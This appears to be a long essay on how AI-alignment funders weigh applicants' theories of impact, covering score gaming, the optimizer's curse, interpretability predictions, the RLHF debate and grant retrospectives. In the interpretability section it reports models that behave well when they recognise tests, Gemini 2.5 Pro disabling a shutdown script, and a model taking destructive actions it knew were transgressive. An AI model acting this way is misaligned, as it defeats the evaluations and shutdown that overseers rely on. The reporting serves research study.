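A decision-maker who expects no gaming gives the score a weight of 1 and does no better than one who ignores it. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the best weight from new data settles at 0.68. Committing to 0.59 is better still, because the benefit of less gaming outweighs the loss from using less of the score's information. This commitment is hard to keep because, once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores are accurate enough that the best weight for judging that batch would be 0.74. If a funder tells applicants that their theory of impact counts for little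 but then lets reviewers use their discretion, the reviewers will probably give it more weight than the funder announced.

A funder also gains from limiting its use of impact statements only if applicants write with that funder in mind. When there are many funders, each has little effect on how applicants write, so it may as well use whatever information it gets. Alignment has few funders, so the largest could probably change how applicants write.

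### Whether persuasive applicants are better researchers

These results depend heavily on the assumption that persuasive skill is unrelated to the value of the research. In the example where persuasion lowered r from one third to 0.25, a correlation of just 0.14 between persuasive skill and value would bring r back to one third. A correlation of −0.14 would lower it to 0.16. The correlation could be negative if careful researchers are reluctant to make bold claims.

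In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) tested whether raising the stakes of a national exam in Brazil changed how well its scores predicted college outcomes. Many students took the exam only as a measure of their school's quality until the federal universities in their state began using it for admissions, which happened at different times in different states. When the stakes rose, the gap in scores between private and public school students widened by about 10%, as would be expected if wealthier students prepared more. Yet the correlation of scores with staying in college and graduating rose by roughly 10% to 30%, and it also rose among students in the same college programmes.

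The preparation seems to have taught students something useful. Private school students improved on a wide range of skills, especially those that best predicted success in college. Students would struggle to do better on a 180-question exam without learning some of the material, whereas an applicant can improve an impact statement by changing a few verbs. The Brazilian result therefore applies best to the parts of a theory of impact that require work on the project, such as finding out how much delay a developer would tolerate from a deception detector.

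A written statement can also be informative simply because it takes effort to write. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with each bid. Before language models were widely used, the proposals most closely tailored to the job tended to come from more able workers, who found tailoring easier. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between tailoring and ability. Workers' reputations and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers relied on the proposals. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would complete the job.

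The 0.55 comes from a model that assumes more able workers find effort easier, so it isn't independent evidence for that explanation. But the loss of predictive power appears directly in the data. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals had become useless, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Alignment funders that support newcomers also have little besides the written proposal to judge them by.

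Employers on the site adapted quickly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by an employer fell by 52% after the site launched its own AI writing tool, with the decline beginning within a month. Employers' choices became more closely related to workers' reputation scores. This shift was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. These employers could see within weeks whether a job had gone well, whereas an alignment funder may wait years to learn that the statements it favours no longer predict a project's value.

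### The optimizer's curse

Even if no applicant exaggerates, the proposals a funder chooses will tend to be worse than they looked. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an error that averages zero. On average, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, or by 1.54 if there are ten options.

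The estimate for the chosen option is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best, and the estimate for the best option is right on average. The chosen option's true value can't be higher than the best option's. So, on average, the estimate for the chosen option is at least as high as its true value.

Real differences between the options reduce this overestimation, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the original figure of 0.22 to an error in the simulation.

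A funder that supports the top 10% of applicants can greatly overestimate the value of the projects it chooses. Suppose that reviewers' estimates correlate at 0.5 with true value and that their errors average zero. The winning projects would appear to be 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, but their true value would average only 0.88 above it. With noisier estimates that correlate at one third, the winners would appear to be 5.3 above the mean but would average 0.58.

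Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before reading the proposal, and to move noisier estimates further. This can change the ranking of projects when some estimates are noisier than others, but if all are equally noisy, it lowers the funder's expectations without changing which projects it chooses.

For example, suppose the average project has a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 across projects. A reviewer estimates the value of the deception detector at 2, with a typical error of 1, and that of a theoretical project at 6, with a typical error of 3. The correction keeps half of the first estimate and a tenth of the second, giving 1.0 for the detector and 0.6 for the theoretical project. Without the correction, the funder would choose the theoretical project because it was harder to assess.

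But if the true values of theoretical projects have a standard deviation of 3, the correction keeps half of that estimate too, and the theoretical project ranks higher, at 3.0 to 1.0. Funders who count on rare great successes believe something like this about speculative work. They can't use the correction to check that belief, because it takes the spread of true values as given. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post about the correction, objected that it isn't obvious where the starting assumptions should come from. In alignment, where nobody has measured the true value of many projects, a funder would have to guess the spread.

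A funder whose reviewers overestimate how readily developers adopt outside tools may spend too much on detectors compared with other kinds of research. Errors that affect every proposal equally don't cause this problem, because the ranking stays the same.

### Whether writing the statement improves the project

The model also assumes that requiring a statement doesn't change the projects, but writing a theory of impact may improve the research. At equal weights, a statement with a correlation of 0.1 reduced the average value of funded projects from 0.88 to 0.73. Improving the projects by 0.15 standard deviations would offset that loss.

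An improvement of that size is plausible if applicants use the theory to choose what to work on. Suppose an applicant has two ideas that differ in value as much as two random applications do, and the applicant's private judgment of their impact has a correlation of one third with their true impact. Choosing the idea that seems better raises the expected value by 0.56 ÷ 3, or 0.19 standard deviations. This is more than twice the 0.08 the funder gained by adding equally accurate statements to its own scoring at equal weights. If the applicant's ideas differ only half as much, the gain is still 0.09.

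Applicants choosing between their own ideas have no reviewer to impress, although they may have a favourite and find reasons for it. A bigger problem is that most people have already chosen a project before they reach the application form. Applicants who expect a reviewer to score the statement may also choose the idea with the better story over the better idea. A funder could avoid both problems by asking people to compare two or three possible projects in an early, unscored conversation.

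The UK AI Security Institute and UKRI both reported benefits from their own programmes, but neither showed that the resulting projects were more valuable. The Brazilian exam gives some indirect support, since students who prepared for it seem to have gained skills that were useful later.

A funder that wants these improvements may have to accept less accurate scores. Frankel and Kartik point out that when people's effort to raise a score is valuable in itself, the decision-maker may want to give the score more weight than accuracy alone would justify. If applicants know that nobody will score their theory of impact, they may have a language model write it and learn nothing. They will think harder about it if they know it counts heavily, but they will spend some of that thought on persuasion.

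The requirement might also lead people with weak projects to withdraw when they can't explain how their work would help. This would save reviewers time but do little to improve the quality of funded projects, because the funder would have rejected nearly all of the weak ones anyway. In the model, when a funder chooses on track record alone, only about 1 in 40 of the projects it funds comes from the least valuable fifth of applications. If the work of writing the statement drove away a similar number of strong applicants, the funder would lose far more than it gained. Language models have made both kinds of withdrawal less likely by making statements easy to write.

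## Theories of impact for interpretability research, checked against what happened

The deception detector from the first section is an interpretability project. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. Training fills a large language model with billions of numbers that no person chose, and the researchers try to work out what those numbers do. They wrote down their theories of impact early and argued about them in public, and enough has happened since to check many of the claims.

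Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 20 arguments that interpretability research would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nanda, then at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote the list in one to three hours. Some of the arguments were technical, such as using interpretability tools in training to steer models away from bad behaviour. Others were political, such as the argument that rival developers might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems. A small discussion group rated the arguments out of 10 and ranked 19 of them, though Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously.

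*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) goes through the list entry by entry. Segerie had taught interpretability and regretted steering so many students into it. The post makes three general objections: methods that don't look inside the model usually do the same job better, the field pursues too many goals at once, and it could do harm by speeding up AI progress or giving developers a false sense of control. The table shows five of Nanda's routes to impact, with the group's ranking and Segerie's main objection to each.

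| Route to impact | Rank in 2022 | Objection in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why models misbehave, which speeds up other alignment research | 1st | Works only if other routes do, and would speed up AI progress too |
| Check a trained model for deception | 2nd | Far beyond current methods, and ordinary prompting would probably find the deception first |
| Find real examples of feared behaviour | 4th | Probably too late by the time such examples exist |
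| Predict how future systems will behave | 7th | Interpretability explains things only after other methods have found them |
| Make inspection a normal step before release | 12th | Testing a model's behaviour is more direct |

### Explaining why models misbehave

The best evidence for the top-ranked route comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which Nanda (2025) describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

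Subtracting part of a model's internal activity could itself cause some bad behaviour, so the 8% may not be the true rate. But the original 0% was clearly misleading, and the researchers gave Anthropic a way to partly correct the problem.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda now leads, explained its own company's model's apparent resistance to human control without needing to look inside the model, as Segerie would have expected. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems to solve, and the model then learned that it would be shut down before finishing. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

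These cases confirm that interpretability can explain some failures that matter to developers. Nanda originally claimed that it would be a "force-multiplier" for alignment research, which remains an open question because nobody seems to have measured how much faster the research went. A fair measurement would count only the failures that methods that take less work couldn't explain.

### Checking models for deception

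Nanda's list contained a strong and a weak version of this route. In the strong version, developers would understand a trained model well enough to be confident it was safe, while in the weak version they would only need to detect deception. Nanda has since given up on the strong version. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

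Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would help with both. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature would match a concept that people recognise, and an auditor could search for the dangerous ones. Segerie thought this plan was doomed. A feature that responds to pictures of guns, for example, may only show that the model can recognise a gun.

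In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising when a user wanted help with something harmful. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and some harmless requests were written to look harmful. The team trained its classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful features to work well on unfamiliar examples, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

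The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each part of the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples. Adapting the sparse autoencoder to chat data closed only about half of the gap.

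The features did help the team spot flaws in its data, such as a difference in how often prompts ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could do this too. In its tests, sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve the collection's accuracy. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

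These results refute a specific prediction about sparse autoencoders, at least for this task. But they support the broader idea of monitoring a model from the inside, because a linear probe also reads internal activity. Reviewers who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether the theory of impact came true, depending on whether they count such simple methods as interpretability. In 2023, Segerie was unsure whether adding or subtracting directions in a model's activity should count, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that much of what it recommends is not interpretability in the field's usual sense.

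How well a theory of impact seems to have predicted a project's value also depends on when it is checked. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, the company used a sparse autoencoder in 2026 to assess its Claude Mythos Preview model, and found features that it labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A funder that had supported sparse autoencoders in 2023 would have looked mistaken in 2025 and less mistaken in 2026. Anthropic's use of the tool doesn't show that it was the best one available, since a simpler probe might have found the same things.

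Deception by a model is also harder to check than harmful intent in a user. The DeepMind researchers knew which requests were harmful, but nobody has a correctly labelled set of models that became deceptive on their own. The closest substitute is for one group to train a model to have a hidden goal and for another group, which doesn't know the goal, to try to find it. Sparse autoencoders have helped to uncover such a goal. This supports the weak version of the route when researchers planted the deception. The question remains open for deception that arises naturally, because a deceptive model that passes every inspection looks the same as an honest one.

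### Finding real examples and predicting future models

The evidence that interpretability can find real examples of feared behaviour is stronger. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A sceptic who saw only the behaviour could have argued that the model was confused, as Gemini was in the shutdown test.

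Nanda expected such examples to convince sceptics and make it easier to coordinate a slowdown if alignment proved very hard. A small part of this was tested with Claude Opus 4.7. According to All Things How, suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested increased its deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic released the model before fully resolving the question. This shows that the evidence could appear without producing the response the theory needed, though one company's decision is weak evidence about whether several companies could agree to slow down.

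One theory in the 2022 list was that interpretability might help predict future systems by finding something like scientific laws of how models change as they grow. Its example was the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns and that appear at about the same time as a sudden improvement during training. Segerie objected that researchers had found the improvement by tracking the model's errors and testing whether it could copy random sequences, and that interpretability had only explained it.

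Three years later the DeepMind team was also doubtful. It thought that most insights into models very different from future systems are not directly useful for safety, and mainly help show which research methods work. There seems to be no clear case of researchers using one model's internals to forecast what a later model would do. The prediction had no deadline, so it hasn't been refuted, but it has the least support of the five.

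### Inspection before release

In 2023 Segerie pointed out that no developer was publicly known to have used interpretability in a leading model such as ChatGPT. By 2026 Anthropic was using it regularly in the assessments it publishes with new models. Its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals, which includes large-scale monitoring of internal activity in records from the model's training. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic also looks for signs that the model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

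The discussion group ranked this route only 12th, yet it now has some of the clearest evidence. The ranking could still be right, because members were rating how much each route mattered and may have thought that inspection was likely but not very valuable. The evidence also comes from a single developer with a long-standing interpretability team. Inspection would become a norm only if other developers did it too and people came to expect it.

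It is less clear whether inspection makes releases safer. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of its alignment assessment of Opus 4.7. The review pointed out that Anthropic had written the assessment under time pressure and that some questions about whether the model recognized tests remained open. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the assessment of the next model drew stronger conclusions than its methods justified. One reason it gives is that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. This weakens Segerie's case for relying on written reasoning and gives developers a reason to look inside models as well.

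### The change of direction and its critics

Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change, including that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. For most projects, the team now recommends starting from a theory of change, choosing a problem that must be solved for powerful AI to go well, finding a related task on which researchers can measure progress with today's models, and trying the simplest methods first. It advises researchers who follow their curiosity instead to check after a fixed period, often about two weeks, whether their ideas help with any such task.

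The team thinks it would have struggled to reach a confident view of sparse autoencoders without tests of this kind. It spent much of 2024 improving measures such as how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. Segerie's written objections had been public since 2023, but a comparison with a linear probe seems to have done more to change the team's mind than the argument over theories of impact did.

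A funder could ask for an early test as part of the theory of impact. For example, a team building a deception detector might promise that within six months it will compare its software with a linear probe on models it did not use for development. Reviewers could judge that test without agreeing on whether future models will be deceptive.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects to choosing research by its theory of impact. Replying to Segerie in 2023, Ngo compared it to asking someone to describe the uses of electricity before anyone knew what electricity was. Segerie answered that this argument could justify any research. Ngo suggested looking instead for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, where researchers can get rapid feedback from reality. Reviewers could score a proposal on those qualities without a theory of impact.

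Ngo made a similar objection to the DeepMind team's new approach, writing that for the most important breakthroughs "it's nearly impossible to identify a theory of change ...", and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. If this is right, impact statements will do worst at identifying the rare great successes that many alignment funders count on. But Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and a funder can't learn from their cases how many equally curious people discovered nothing. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

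The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team still recommends less of it because they think researchers already choose it too often for its intellectual appeal. They consider Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, an unusually successful exception. Lindsey's team mostly explores whatever seems interesting about a model and uses measurable tasks as a final check.

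*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability always has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, only the work that wins those comparisons will survive, even if it adds little understanding. AI researcher Dan Hendrycks had the opposite complaint, that the change came too late. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems because he had doubts about it, and he thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He blamed the community's excessive admiration of a few leading figures.

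### Judging the predictions with hindsight

Interpretability is a convenient case because the field attracted enough people and money to make its theories of impact well known. Theories about research that led to nothing are mostly in forgotten posts and rejected applications. Interpretability, like the UK's impact case studies, therefore can't show how often such predictions come true.

A list of 20 routes will probably also include some that succeed by luck. If each independently had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one success would be 88%. An applicant usually has to name one or two routes. In a later comment on the list, Nanda thought it better to have many routes in mind than to reason backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change". That is sensible advice for a researcher, but a funder who accepts a long list of possible benefits will later find it very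 hard to show that the applicant was wrong.

Nanda and Segerie set few deadlines or thresholds, so anyone who judges their claims now has to decide what counts as success while knowing what happened. The list may also have helped make some of its predictions come true. For example, *Impact stories for model internals* describes an exercise inspired by the list, which a 2023 workshop used to help AI researchers think through their aims. People who found the arguments convincing may then have made developers inspect their models. This would be a real impact, but it would not show that a reviewer could have predicted it from the list alone.

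The case shows two ways a theory of impact can go wrong. Its writers can correctly predict that developers will want something but misjudge which tool will provide it, and the tool can reach developers without changing their decisions. Every interpretability applicant in 2023 could also have cited the same list, so the list might have helped a funder decide how much to spend on the field but could not have helped it choose between two interpretability projects.

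### Human feedback and the sign of an impact

Segerie argued that interpretability could also do harm, for example because the discovery of induction heads had already led to better model designs. A longer-running dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Researchers developed RLHF partly as alignment work, and they still disagree about whether its impact was good or bad.

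Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that researchers needed to put basic solutions into practice before they could study harder problems. He says that building RLHF would show where it failed, and that more ambitious methods would need many of the same components. Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible as a product. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of that effect.

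Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In Christiano's view, training it on examples of good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect. Christiano guessed that all of their own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

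Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement when they put numbers on their claims. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was probably willing to accept that. Christiano then estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

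Even if Christiano and Habryka had agreed on the number of weeks, that would not have settled whether the impact was good or bad. Christiano expects most useful safety research to happen when AI systems are close to dangerous, and thinks that slowing progress early would make later progress faster and more abrupt. On that view, losing a few weeks in 2022 did little harm, and the public noticing AI earlier might even have helped. Habryka worried that more companies would join the race and that regulation would become harder. Neither estimated how much RLHF had improved later safety research, so they had no common unit for comparing the benefits with the harms.

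New evidence didn't resolve the dispute either. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Sydney, that behaved aggressively towards users. Observers guessed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable and an unviable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because older models without RLHF lacked some of its faults.

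Christiano believes that others would have developed RLHF anyway, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of the work. He argues that developing it earlier let researchers start sooner on the next methods. But those methods turned out to need models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited. He called this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact.

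Segerie recommends that a theory of impact explain why a project's benefits outweigh its possible harms. To do this in 2017, an RLHF applicant would have had to foresee a consumer product five years away. Funders can at least let reviewers record expected harm, as the ARM Fund does with its scale from −5 to +5. If one reviewer gave RLHF a 4 and another gave it a −4, the average of 0 would wrongly suggest that they thought the work didn't matter.

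## What AI safety funders' payout reports and retrospectives show

Nanda's list gave theories of impact for a whole field, but funders have to choose between particular applicants. Several AI safety funders publish payout reports, which list their grants and often explain the reasons for each. A few people have also published retrospectives on how earlier grants turned out. These documents are the closest thing to direct evidence on how alignment funders use theories of impact, but they contain almost no information about rejected applicants.

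### Why managers said yes

The Long-Term Future Fund explained many of its decisions at length, especially in its early years. The table covers seven grants it approved and one made through Manifund. These examples were chosen to illustrate different kinds of reasons, so they don't show how common each kind was.

| Grant | Amount | Main stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner, alignment research (2023) | $220,000 | High-quality work, in directions the manager doubted | Person |
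| Vanessa Kosoy, mathematical theory of alignment (2022–23) | $100,000 | Other people's good opinion of the work | Reference |
| John Wentworth, testing a hypothesis about how AI systems form concepts (2021) | $35,000 | A large body of influential work | Person |
| David Krueger, new university lab (2021) | $200,000 | More students could train in AI safety; strong publications; few other funds open to the students | Theory of impact, person, funding gap |
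| Amon Elders, PhD (2021) | $250,000 | Promising student whom most other funders could not support | Funding gap, person |
| Philip Thomas, software library (2021) | $250,000 | The approach deals with real safety concerns | Theory of impact |
| Anonymous, interpretability tool (2021) | $14,125 | A new way to understand and audit networks | Theory of impact |
| Jesse Hoogland's team, later called Timaeus (2023) | $143,200 | The main donor had mentored Hoogland | Person |

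Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), disagreed with the direction of most of Alex Turner's research. He still called the grants to Turner "probably among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years" in the fund's report on January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Turner had found more of interest in his research directions than Habryka expected. When Habryka first recommended Turner in 2019, he relied on other researchers' excitement about the work and doubted that he would have recommended the grant without it. A fund that required its manager to find the theory of impact convincing might have rejected Turner. However, Habryka was judging his own decisions, and the results that impressed him were research insights, which are an early step toward reducing AI risk.

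Habryka had read little of Kosoy's central work and had found nobody who could explain it simply. He suggested it might help by exposing mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but warned that he did not particularly trust this prediction. Wentworth's past work carried even more weight. Four of the six managers gave his application the maximum score. Later in 2021 the fund recommended another $50,000 for general research with no set topic, so that grant could hardly have rested on a theory of what the research would achieve.

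In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, Adam Gleave, another manager, set out a fuller theory of impact for Krueger's lab. Students who already cared about AI safety could work on it during their PhDs, which Gleave thought would save each six months to a year of catching up afterwards. The lab might also attract researchers from outside effective altruism, the movement through which many people had entered the field. Gleave presented these arguments as his own, so readers can't tell how many Krueger had made in the application. If managers work out the later steps in a theory of impact themselves, the applicant's account of those steps may make little difference.

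A funding gap can also be evidence about the applicant. Gleave was wary of funding PhDs because strong students can usually find money elsewhere, so a disproportionate number of those who come to the fund have been rejected by others. Elders was ineligible for most other sources, so the lack of other funding was not a bad sign. The research topic was still tentative, and Gleave's main worry was that it might have no effect on the long-term future. The fund still committed $250,000, the largest of the 27 grants listed.

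Two grants in the fund's report on late 2021, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, depended more on the idea. Evan Hubinger recommended paying an engineer to build a library of "Seldonian" algorithms, machine-learning methods designed to be safe and fair. Hubinger liked the general approach more than the existing algorithms, and worried that Thomas had little experience managing engineers. The other grant was for an interpretability tool. Gleave listed several familiar benefits, including checking networks before release, but the proposal stood out for its technique. Gleave considered it somewhat speculative, and the fund paid for only three months, with possible renewal if the results showed promise, which made it less important to predict the outcome correctly.

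Managers' written reasons may understate how much theories of impact mattered. From 2022 to early 2023, the fund approved 50.0% of the applications it considered in full but only 37.4% of all applications, so it rejected about a quarter of all applications at first glance. If it rejected some of those for lacking a plausible route to impact, theories of impact had already affected its decisions before managers compared the remaining applicants. The fund also showed each report to the grantees before publishing it, which probably encouraged managers to praise people and leave out doubts. In that period, 52 of the 327 grantees asked the fund not to publish a report about their grant.

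One grant from outside alignment research suggests that a theory of impact can help a funder decide what to check later, even if it plays no part in selection. In 2022 the fund gave $200,000 to the founders of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated the application, wanted three good engineers to keep working together on projects of this kind, and wrote that the grant was not an investment in the theory of change for prediction markets. By June 2023 the team was doing at least as well as Zhang had expected, but Zhang had become more confused about the grant's value. Zhang had made no prediction about how the team's work would help.

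### What became of 23 early grants

In 2021, Nuño Sempere checked what became of the grants from two Long-Term Future Fund rounds, at least two years after the fund made them (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*). Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, contacted a few people, and compared the results with what the fund seemed to have hoped for.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
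|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, six did worse, and six had too little information to judge. The success rate is 65% among the 17 grants that Sempere could judge. Among all 23, it is between 48%, if every unknown grant failed, and 74%, if every one succeeded. The unknown grants received 36% of the money. Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Counting those as unknown too widens the range to between 39% and 79%.

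The categories compare each grant with expectations, so they don't measure how valuable it was. A grant with low expectations could exceed them and still be less valuable than an ambitious grant that fell short. Sempere also set the expectations after learning the results, and no one else independently rated the same grants.

Sempere published only two of the individual assessments. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant "more successful than expected" but noted that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which nobody had measured. Sempere rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow "as successful as expected", largely because its organiser reported that the grant had kept it open until 2020 and that it had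 since supported itself. In both cases, Sempere rated whether the project had gone well, and the later steps in its theory of impact remained untested.

Many of the grants funded work outside alignment research. The 2019 round, for example, paid for a forecasting website, a biosecurity meeting and copies of a novel for winners of mathematics competitions. These projects are easier to judge than theoretical research because funders can check whether they took place, so a success rate that combines the two can't be applied to a fund that supports only alignment.

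Sempere observed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. This fits the managers' habit of choosing by past work, but the review gives no figures for the difference. Experienced people are also more likely to have a website, publications and an audience, so a quick search would find their successes and miss those of a newcomer who hadn't posted their work. Sempere followed up on some grantees with little online presence and found that several had results that were unpublished or hard to find.

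When a reader asked which kinds of project had done best, Sempere replied that individual researchers had mostly done well, and that those who hadn't done well seemed to have had less well-defined plans. This may be the closest anyone has come to checking whether clear written plans go with better results in this field. But Sempere had read only the fund's published summaries, not the applications, and admitted that a plan might look less well defined once it had failed. A fairer check would be to have someone rate the original plans without knowing how the projects turned out.

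### Good and poor fits at Manifund

Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who choose grants on their own judgment. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) reviews three of these grants that Manifund was proud of and three that seemed less suitable. Richardson had recently joined Manifund and described these assessments as low-confidence.

The three good grants went to Timaeus, the newsletter ChinaTalk, and a 2024 survey of AI safety research. Timaeus wanted to study how structure develops inside neural networks during training and find out whether this research programme was worth pursuing, a modest goal that somebody could check within two years. Richardson concluded that the programme was worth pursuing, citing several papers and evidence for one of its central ideas. ChinaTalk grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers and covered the Chinese AI company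 DeepSeek before most Western media did.

The survey of AI safety research appeared as promised but got about half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong as the previous year's edition. A planned report for policymakers was never made because the funder approached for it declined. Richardson and Neel Nanda disagreed about the grant's value even after seeing these results. Richardson would still have supported it, while Nanda, who had put money into it, was less sure that it had been particularly good.

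The less suitable grants were $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new test of AI systems, $250,000 to the Center for AI Safety for a publishing platform, and $100,000 to SaferAI, which studies how companies manage risk. Manifund did not consider these failures. The main complaint was about counterfactual value, because all three organisations were already established and Manifund's editor thought other funders would support grantees like them anyway.

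Richardson's one objection to Epoch's likely impact was that better tests might help companies make AI more capable. Outsiders could not assess that risk because the proposal was confidential. Dan Hendrycks, who had chosen the publishing platform and also ran the organisation behind it, objected to the platform's inclusion because it had launched only two weeks earlier. That is a fair objection to calling a project a failure, but Richardson's main concern, that Hendrycks had used the budget to support his own organisation's project, doesn't depend on results.

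### A 53-fold return

In June 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026) used this to calculate what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a company. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credited it with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million. Timaeus had raised $599,700 in 2023, and

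$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53.

By this calculation, the $143,000 that came through Manifund would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent in total on regranting.

The calculation assumes that all donations in a year form a single funding round, and that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself in each round. If that fraction is *f*, a round that raises *R* implies a value of *R* ÷ *f* for the whole organisation. The value therefore grew 53-fold, whatever *f* was. But the early donors' return would have been lower, because investors own a smaller share of a company each time it sells new shares. Timaeus raised more money in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the early donors' share would have shrunk three times, and their return would be

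53 × (1 − *f*)³.

The table shows how the result depends on this fraction and on how much of the 2026 grant Timaeus deserves credit for.

| Share of the 2026 grant credited to Timaeus | Ignoring the shrinking share | 10% sold in each round | 20% sold in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13-fold | 10-fold | 7-fold |
| 20% | 53-fold | 39-fold | 27-fold |
| 50% | 133-fold | 97-fold | 68-fold |

The grant would have to return about 36 times its size to repay the whole regranting budget. With Manifund's own 20% credit, it would do so if Timaeus had sold 10% in each round, but not if it had sold 20%. Nobody actually bought or sold shares, so neither column can be shown to be right.

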